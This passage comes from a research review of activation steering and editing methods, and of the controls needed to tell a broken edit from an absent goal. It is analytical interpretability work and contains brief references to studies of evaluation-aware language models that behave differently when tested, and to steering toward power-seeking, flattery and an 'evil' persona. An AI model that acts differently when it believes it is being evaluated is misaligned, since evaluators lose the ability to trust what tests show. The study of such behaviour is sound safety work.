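They also trained a world model on Mountain Car, a simple game in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. The network turns each video frame into 64 numbers and predicts the next frame. From 100 recorded runs, they averaged the activations for each range of positions and drew a curve through the averages. They then edited the activations to move the car's position from −0.4 to 0.4 in 20 steps, either along the curve or along a straight line. Along the curve, the decoded images showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end position.

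For this task, the numerical evidence is a correlation of distances rather than the naturalness score. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the corresponding curve of outputs, while straight-line distances had a correlation of only 0.06. The second figure is low because the activation curve nearly closes on itself, with the wall on the left close to the goal on the right. The "outputs" here are probabilities that the researchers calculated from each activation's distance to the average activation for each position, not predictions by the network. A close match was therefore likely, which makes the 0.99 weaker evidence than it seems. The decoded images are better evidence, though nobody compared them with what a simulator would show.

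### Curved edits without an ordered list

Wurgaft and colleagues needed to know the correct answer to every prompt and the order of the answers. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), Oozeer, Raval and colleagues avoid this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an activation and then rebuilds it. They train it so that the distance between two compressed activations matches the difference between the answer probabilities the two activations produce. To find a path between two activations, they adjust 50 points along it until it is as short as possible by this measure. Training requires a list of possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, but no labels for individual prompts.

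They tested the method on the same four tasks in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The naturalness scores from these tests seem to be averages over a path, not sums, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Score, fitted curve | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Score, autoencoder path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
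| Final probability of target, line or curve | 4.9% | 12.8% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Final probability of target, autoencoder path | 20.2% | 46.7% | 7.4% | 78.5% |

Here the fitted curve was no more natural than the straight line. This is only weak evidence against curves, because neither edit had much effect. Both changed the activation along 64 directions and left the rest unchanged. With 21 phrasings of each weekday question, much more of the variation probably lay outside those directions, so the unchanged part may have counteracted the edit. Oozeer and colleagues point out that an edit that barely changes the model's behavior is trivially natural, which may also be why the autoencoder did worse on letters and ages.

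The autoencoder method replaced the whole activation. A straight path that did the same would end at the same point, so the shape of the method's path can't explain its higher final probabilities. Oozeer and colleagues leave the comparison with such a straight path for future work, so it is unclear how much the learned curve contributes, even on the weekday task.

Their method also learns its distances from outputs, so a change that later layers don't use adds almost no distance. A path can therefore give natural outputs while passing through unnatural activations. Versions that operated in the 64 directions did not steer the model, whether the researchers trained them on outputs or on activations alone.

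Curveball steering handles concepts with two classes, such as power-seeking and its opposite. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, use kernel principal component analysis, which describes activations with curved coordinates. If φ converts an activation to these coordinates and φ⁻¹ converts it back approximately, the edited activation is

*h*′ = φ⁻¹(φ(*h*) + α*z*) + (*h* − φ⁻¹(φ(*h*)))

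Here *z* points from the average of one class to the average of the other in the curved coordinates. The term in the last brackets is the part of the original activation that the coordinates don't capture. Adding it back preserves details of that activation, but it also generally moves the result off the fitted surface and leaves in place any copy of the old content outside the coordinates.

To test the effect of curvature, Raval and colleagues placed two classes of artificial activations on patches of a sphere in a 512-dimensional space. They varied a curvature setting κ from 0.1 to 20 and the steering strength from 0 to 20. Linear steering and Curveball performed similarly when κ was below 2. When κ was above about 8, linear steering pushed points far from the surface, and above 10 it deviated about three times as much as Curveball. Curveball ended at least as close to the target class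 as linear steering in 72.9% of conditions.

The test confounds curvature with relative step size, because the sphere's radius is 10/κ and so shrinks from 100 to 0.5 while the range of steering strengths stays the same. A straight step that barely leaves the large sphere can be many times the width of the small one. The results may therefore be due as much to oversized steps as to curvature. The strengths also aren't equivalent between methods, since linear steering applies them in the original space and Curveball applies them in the curved coordinates.

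In language models, Curveball produced a larger shift than linear steering in seven of eight multiple-choice comparisons. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering. On open-ended traits, it was stronger in only three of eight comparisons, and for rudeness in the same model it was much weaker (26.1 points out of 100, compared with 85.7). These figures measure how strong the behavior was, not how natural the activations were.

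### Correcting an edit with a diffusion model

A fitted curve covers one concept at a time. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, tried to model everything that a language model's activations contain. They trained diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Training mixes a real activation *z*₀ with random noise ε,

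*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*z*₀ + *t*ε

and teaches the network to predict ε − *z*₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Starting from pure noise and following this direction backward in small steps produces a new activation.

The researchers compared 50,000 generated activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures differences in the averages and in how the values vary together. For the smaller Llama model, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for their largest diffusion model and 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. Two sets of activations can match on these statistics and still differ in shape, so the test could miss some unnatural combinations of values.

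To correct an edit, Luo and colleagues start from the edited activation instead of pure noise:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Rescale each number by its natural average and spread.
3. Mix the result with an equal share of noise (*t* = 0.5).
4. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise, in about 20 steps.
5. Undo the rescaling and let the language model continue.

More noise makes the correction stronger. Suppose one number in the activation naturally follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the edit raises it to 6. At *t* = 0.5, a perfect diffusion model would return about 4.2 on average, which is still far outside the natural range. At *t* = 0.8, it would return about 1.5, which removes three quarters of the edit.

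The procedure also changes activations that nobody edited. When Luo and colleagues applied it to the larger model's activations on ordinary text, the prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

They tested the correction on 500 sparse-autoencoder features, three personality traits and positive sentiment. A language model scored how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Weakening the edit would also make the text more fluent, so the researchers varied the edit's magnitude and compared the trade-off between concept strength and fluency with and without the correction. With the correction, the text expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency.

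With an "evil" persona, for example, a coefficient of 3 with the correction gave the same fluency as a coefficient of 2 without it. That fluency was only 34 out of 100, so the correction allowed a stronger effect for the same damage but did not prevent the damage. In the sentiment test, the correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation, and larger diffusion models gave better results. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same correction to networks trained on protein sequences.

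### When the correction removes the edit

The diffusion model receives only the noisy, edited activation, with no indication of which part the researcher changed on purpose. It may therefore treat the intended change as an error.

The maze agent's redundant channels illustrate the problem. Suppose each of the eleven cheese channels is reduced to one number, +1 when the cheese is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and both locations are equally common. The cheese is on the left, and a researcher edits some of the numbers to move it to the right. With *t* = 0.5, a perfect diffusion model would always return eleven matching numbers, but sometimes they would all be −1 instead of the intended +1.

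| Edit | Chance that the result encodes the new location |
|---|---|
| One channel set to +1 | 0.3% |
| Six channels set to +1 | 62% |
| All eleven channels set to +1 | More than 99.9% |
| One channel set to +10 | 50% |
| One channel set to +20 | 99.9% |

In the first row, the correction almost always restores the old location. The activation then looks natural, the mouse walks sensibly to the old location, and a researcher could conclude that the network doesn't pursue the cheese. In the last row, the correction completes the edit by changing the other ten channels to match the edited one. A real diffusion model may handle such an extreme value less well, since its training data contained none.

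A correction can only return states like those in its training sample. If the sample comes from the agent's training mazes, the correction may move cheese from the bottom-left corner back toward the top right. Sampling mazes with the cheese in every part of the maze would fix this. The same fix won't work for an impossible Othello board, because no real run can produce one. The correction would tend to undo the flipped disc or change others to fit it, so the experiment would no longer test the impossible board.

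Some methods pull activations toward familiar states by design. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) learns a surface from runs where the model answered correctly, and moves activations back to it when they drift too far. This makes sense for preventing mistakes in mathematics, but it could remove a false belief a researcher had planted.

Other methods reduce the edit on unfamiliar inputs. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, multiply the steering strength by

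*g* = min(1, (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*))

where *r* is the share of reference prompts that are less unusual than the current one, and *p* is a chosen cutoff. With *p* = 0.9, a prompt more unusual than 95% of the reference prompts gets half the normal steering, and one more unusual than all of them gets none. When the researchers added a similar gate to four steering methods fitted for truthfulness, scores on general knowledge and school mathematics stayed close to those of the unedited model. Truthfulness scores fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. The methods thus preserved other abilities partly by not editing. In an experiment with unseen mazes, such a gate could switch off the edit in exactly the cases of interest, so a researcher would need to report how often it did.

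One remedy is to give the generative model more information about the intended result. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a similar model that also receives a written description of the desired behavior. Luo and colleagues suggest also giving the diffusion model the original, noise-free activation as an input, which should preserve more of it. Their model also treats each text position separately, so it can't detect a contradiction between two positions.

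Even a natural activation with the right content may have little effect when it is inserted at only one layer. In two experiments on language models, Shih and colleagues replaced the activation at one layer with the one the model naturally has when it performs the target task. This had less than 2% of the effect of also replacing the activations at all the remaining layers. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change and produced 54% and 82% of that effect, respectively. If the researchers had restricted those edits to natural sizes at one layer, they would have seen almost no response, even though the models could perform the task.

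A researcher therefore needs to check the content of an edit as well as its naturalness. Most of these studies do so only through the model's outputs.

| Study | Check on the intended content | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Whether the answers pass through the values in order | Whether later reasoning would use the new value |
| Oozeer and colleagues | Whether the target is the most probable answer at the end of the path | Changes to anything other than the answer |
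| Raval and colleagues | Probability of the matching choice, or a trait score | Loss of other content |
| Luo and colleagues | A language model's rating of the concept in the text | Loss of details from the prompt |

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a stricter test, using transformers trained on artificial processes for which the correct prediction can be calculated exactly from any set of beliefs. After changing one belief and leaving another alone, the researchers compare the network's prediction with three calculated ones: one as if the edit did nothing, one as if only the intended belief changed, and one as if both beliefs now came from an unrelated sequence. The network's prediction would match the first if a correction had erased the edit, and would be closer to the third if the edit had overwritten too much.

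Reading the edited activation with a probe would be easier but less reliable. In the same study, probes sometimes picked up minor directions that reflected a belief but had little effect on the predictions. For the maze agent, the corresponding test would compare the edited network's move probabilities with those from three real mazes: the original, the same maze with the cheese in the new place, and an unrelated maze.

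## Telling a broken representation from an absent goal

A researcher who edits the cheese into the bottom-left corner and predicts that the mouse will go there assumes that the network pursues cheese, that the edit gives later layers a coherent record of the new location, and that the network can find a route there. If the mouse goes elsewhere, one or more of these assumptions may be false, but the failure alone doesn't show which. The prediction itself may also be wrong, as when the Sokoban agent dropped an imposed route because a shorter one was available.

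### How much a failure should count

Suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 that the network pursues cheese. If it does and the edited state is coherent, the mouse follows the edit with probability 0.9, where the missing 0.1 allows for routes it can't find. If the network lacks the goal, or the edit broke the representation, the mouse still ends up in the corner with probability 0.1. Let *b* be the probability that an edit breaks the representation. A network with the goal then fails with probability 0.1(1 − *b*) + 0.9*b* = 0.1 + 0.8*b*, and one without it fails with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule,

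P(goal | failure) = (0.1 + 0.8*b*)/(1 + 0.8*b*)

| Chance that an edit breaks the state | Belief in the goal after a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If edits rarely break the state, one failure is strong evidence against the goal. If they usually do, it is hardly evidence at all.

Repeating the edit helps only if the failures have separate causes. Suppose each of ten edits has its own 70% chance of breaking the state. Ten failures then lower the probability that the goal is present to 0.04. But if there is a 70% chance that the method is faulty and breaks every edit, ten failures leave the probability at 0.41, almost the same as after the first failure.

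A small editing test by Arghal and colleagues shows how many failures can share a cause. They moved either the agent or the goal square in a 7×7 text grid to make pairs of grids that called for different moves, and kept only pairs where the unedited agent chose an optimal move on both grids. Then they copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, at three layers. The agent's move never changed in 456 attempts. Because the agent had moved toward the goal square on both unedited grids, these failures alone don't show that it doesn't pursue that square. Copying activations at all layers at once did change its move, at least when the researchers copied them at the grid text or at the position just before the answer. They conclude that the relevant information is spread over many layers.

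### When the expected behavior has another cause

The opposite error is to take the expected behavior as proof of the goal when the edit produced it through a hidden pathway, like the silent unit in Grant and colleagues' circuit. In the example, suppose such pathways make a network without the goal follow the edit with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. With *b* at 10%, a success then raises the probability of the goal to only 0.67 instead of 0.89, and a failure lowers it to only 0.23 instead of 0.17.

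An edit can also act on the form of an answer rather than its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length. With the original answer labels, the steering vectors did far better, with an average standardized effect of 4.94. When the labels were reversed, the average effect was zero. A vector that acted only on the meaning of the answers should have worked about equally well with either labeling. Comparing the steering vectors with random ones under the original labels alone could not have revealed this problem. In the maze, Shih and colleagues' test, which keeps the edit fixed while altering the walls, would guard against it.

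Researchers can estimate both kinds of error on a network whose behavior they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a language model trained to write Python code with type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. A steering vector made the model act as if it were in ordinary use during an evaluation. Because training had produced this difference in behavior, the researchers would have known that the edit was at fault if the vector had failed.

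For the maze, a researcher could train one network to find cheese anywhere and another to go to the top-right corner, then apply the same editing method to both. The first network's failure rate would estimate 0.1 + 0.8*b*, and the second's success rate would show how often the method produces the expected behavior in a network that lacks the goal. These rates would apply to a third network only if it stored locations in a similar way.

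### Five controls

Without such a reference network, a researcher can test the assumptions separately.

| Control | Reassuring result | What this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A real input that describes the same state | The network behaves as predicted | The network lacks the goal or the ability in this situation |
| Reading the state at later layers | The new location is still there | Later layers restored the old location |
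| Testing unrelated abilities | They are intact | The edit did general damage |
| Random edits of equal size | They don't produce the same behavior | Any disturbance of this size would have done it |
| Varying the magnitude | The behavior is stable over a range | The edit was simply too weak or too strong |

A sensible first test is the real input, because it requires no edit. If the mouse goes to real cheese in the bottom-left corner but ignores an edit that puts cheese there, the problem is probably the edit. The real maze may even be enough to show whether the network has the goal, in which case the edit shows only whether the network takes the cheese's location from the activations that the researcher changed. This control isn't available for an impossible state, because no real input can produce one.

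The real input has to describe the same state as the edit, which can be difficult to achieve. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a language model that produces a marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Stating in the prompt that this was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero, while stating that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, probably because a deployed model can still be undergoing an evaluation. Activation vectors also changed the rate less than text did, so a researcher who tried only vectors would have underestimated how much the model's behavior depends on the situation.

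*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an edit survives, using sequences of letters from artificial processes. Each process moves between a few hidden states and produces a letter at every step. The best prediction of the next letter depends on the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. Linear probes could read these probabilities, called the belief state, from six language models, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layers. The researchers wrote a different belief state into one layer and used probes at later layers to read the next-letter predictions that it implied. Later layers tended to erase edits made in roughly the first third of the network and restore the original belief state. Later edits mostly lasted, though not in the Gemma models.

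A probe will almost certainly find the edited quantity if the researcher wrote it along the probe's own direction, so probing for a consequence of the edit is more informative. In the maze, this could be the first step of the route to the new location. Even then, a probe trained on natural activations may misread an unnatural one.

Whether an edit appears to damage unrelated abilities depends heavily on which abilities one tests. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four language models toward and away from seven behaviors, such as flattering the user. For each behavior, Raj used only steering magnitudes that appeared to lower scores by at most 3 percentage points on each of three tests of knowledge and common sense. These edits still lowered accuracy on school mathematics by an average of 10.24 points and raised perplexity by 6.63%. The average drop in mathematics is hard to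 dismiss, even though the test had only 64 questions and just 14 of the 56 edits caused a drop clearly larger than sampling noise.

The test should require the same skills as the predicted behavior. A mouse that avoids walls may still be unable to plan a route. A better test would use the same kind of edit to place the cheese in the top-right corner, where a cheese-seeking network and a corner-seeking one should both go. If the mouse can't get there, its failure to reach the bottom-left corner isn't evidence against either goal.

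Random edits show what a disturbance does regardless of its content. Raj compared the real vectors used in 109 edits with three kinds of random vector. The first kind had the same length as the real vector, and the second came from the same examples with their labels shuffled. Raj scaled the third until it disrupted answers to unrelated questions about as much as the real vector did. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the three controls had average effects close to zero.

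Those averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a random vector and its opposite are equally likely, and the effects of small edits in opposite directions cancel. The average would be near zero even if individual random vectors had large effects. A better test is how often a random vector does as well as the real one. Raj checked this too, but used only 20 random vectors of each kind per edit, so the estimate is rough. For a failed edit, it is better to compare signs of breakdown, such as the mouse walking back and forth, because these don't cancel. The third kind of control is the most useful here, because much of a random vector may lie in directions that later layers ignore.

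A stricter comparison uses an edit built the same way for a different target. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) explains that two vectors built from instructions naming different ethical frameworks share any general effect of being instructed. Subtracting one vector's result from the other's removes that effect, while subtracting a random vector's result doesn't. The vectors for different frameworks turned out to be interchangeable. In the maze, one would write the cheese into the bottom-left corner and then into the bottom-right. If the mouse behaves the same way both times, it isn't responding to the location.

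As a related control, Balcells and colleagues wrote random beliefs into the models. The predictions did not move toward those implied by the intended belief, so the content of the edit mattered. But Balcells and colleagues did not report whether the predictions moved toward those implied by the random belief. No sequence of letters leads to most random beliefs, so this comparison would have shown whether the models can use an impossible state.

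Varying the magnitude can include reversing the edit. When Raj had the models write free text, another model rated the text's flattery from 0 to 4. The average was 1.35 with steering away from flattery, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering toward it. But for made-up facts, steering in either direction raised the rating from 1.86 to about 2.08. An edit that has the same effect when reversed is probably causing a general disturbance. Both vectors had been chosen for their effects on multiple-choice questions, which didn't guarantee control over free text.

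No single control is decisive, but each can change how much a failure counts as evidence against the goal. Suppose that 70% of edits break the state, and that coherent states pass a check 90% of the time and broken ones 20% of the time. An edit that passes then has a 34% chance of having broken the state. If the network still fails to follow the edit, the probability that it has the goal drops from 50% to 29%, compared with 42% without the check.

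### Why a distance alarm can mislead

A program that warned of off-manifold edits would make some of this work unnecessary. The distance check in the *reward-lens* library gives such a warning when a patched activation's Mahalanobis distance from the center of the fitted Gaussian, measured relative to the natural spread, is above 2.

The library applies a cutoff of 2 to whole vectors. That cutoff is sensible for a single number, since about 95% of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of its center, but every dimension of a vector adds to the distance. In *d* dimensions, the average squared distance of natural points is *d*, so a typical natural point lies about √*d* from the center.

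| Dimensions | Typical distance of a natural point | Natural points flagged, if Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 95% |
| 4,096 | 64 | Practically all |

One of the two networks in the *reward-lens* paper has activations of 4,096 numbers. If the code follows the published formula, the alarm will flag almost every activation of that network, edited or not. The paper reports no test of the alarm.

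The distance cutoff should grow with the number of dimensions. The statistics package in docs.rs' *u-insight 0.9.1* sets it using a chi-squared distribution and by default flags only points in the top 2.5%. For 4,096 dimensions, that puts the cutoff at about 65.4, which would miss many edits, because shifting a typical activation by ten standard deviations along one direction raises its distance only from 64 to about 64.8. It is better to measure distance separately along the directions the edit changed, where a small cutoff is appropriate.

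The fit also needs a lot of data. A covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers can't be inverted unless the sample contains more than 4,096 activations. The paper's experiments used about 1,390 responses per network, and a researcher with only that much data would have to simplify the matrix before inverting it.

*reward-lens* then sorts the flagged patches by their effect. The networks it studies score two responses, and a patch's effect is how much it changes the gap between the scores. The library labels a flagged patch harmless if it changes the gap by less than 10%, and pernicious otherwise. If more than 30% of the patches in a run are pernicious, the library marks the run as unreliable. Because the distance test flags nearly everything, these labels depend almost entirely on effect size.

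A patch can have a large effect without working through an unnatural route. Researchers use patching to find the parts of a network that matter, and a patch that exactly reverses a preference by ordinary means changes the gap by 200%. In one of the paper's tests, replacing the output of the first feed-forward block changed a score by 30.3, while the average gap for pairs of that type was 6.4. According to the paper, patches in early layers can have large effects because nothing later in the network can make up for them. The library's rule would classify patches like this as pernicious, so a run would seem less reliable the more parts the network depended on.

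A small effect can hide a dormant behavioral change, so it isn't proof of safety either. The library's terms "harmless" and "pernicious" come from Grant and colleagues, who acknowledge that they have no principled way to classify harm for every claim. Holding later neurons within their natural ranges, as Liu and Chen did, tests the route more directly than measuring the size of the effect does.

### Scoring moves on the agent's own map

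A researcher can avoid off-manifold activations by making no edits. Arghal and colleagues did this when they compared their agent's moves with its decoded map.

The agent was OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the agent ten times on each grid. At every step, the model received the whole grid as text, wrote out some reasoning and chose a move. The probe used activations from layer 15 at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning began. Given a pair of coordinates, it estimated whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The researchers placed the agent and the goal on the squares the probe rated most probable, worked out the best moves on the resulting map, and compared them with the agent's actual moves.

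| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Truly suboptimal moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the last column that a substantial share of the agent's errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The other columns make this less certain, because the true grid predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did. The rates imply that about 8% of all moves were optimal only on the decoded map and about 13% only on the true grid. If the agent acted on its internal map and the probe decoded that map accurately, we would expect the first figure to be larger.

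One possible reason is that the agent can reread the text of the grid while it reasons, so its move need not depend on the map it had beforehand. Arghal and colleagues suggest another reason, that choosing a single square each for the agent and the goal discards the uncertainty in a blurred map. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But extra candidates also give any move more chances to count as optimal.

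In grids with few walls, 88.4% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true map were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 37.4% in mazes without loops. The study gives no chance baseline for either figure. The probe may be less accurate in dense mazes, but chance agreement is also less likely there, because a maze without loops has only one optimal move at each step, while an open grid often has two out of four. Scoring the same moves on maps decoded from other grids of the same type would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

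An agent can also make a suboptimal move because it is drawn to something other than the goal. In a variant of the task with a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. An inaccurate map could coincide with such a move without causing it.

This method can't create the situation that would best separate two goals, because a researcher has to wait for the agent to misplace the goal square in a useful way. An edit can put the square anywhere. To combine the two methods, a researcher could find a step where the agent made a wrong move that would have been right if its decoded map were correct, then replace the mistaken record with activations from a run in which the map was accurate. If the move became correct, the mistaken record probably caused the error. The 456 failed patches suggest that the replacement would have to cover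 more than one layer.
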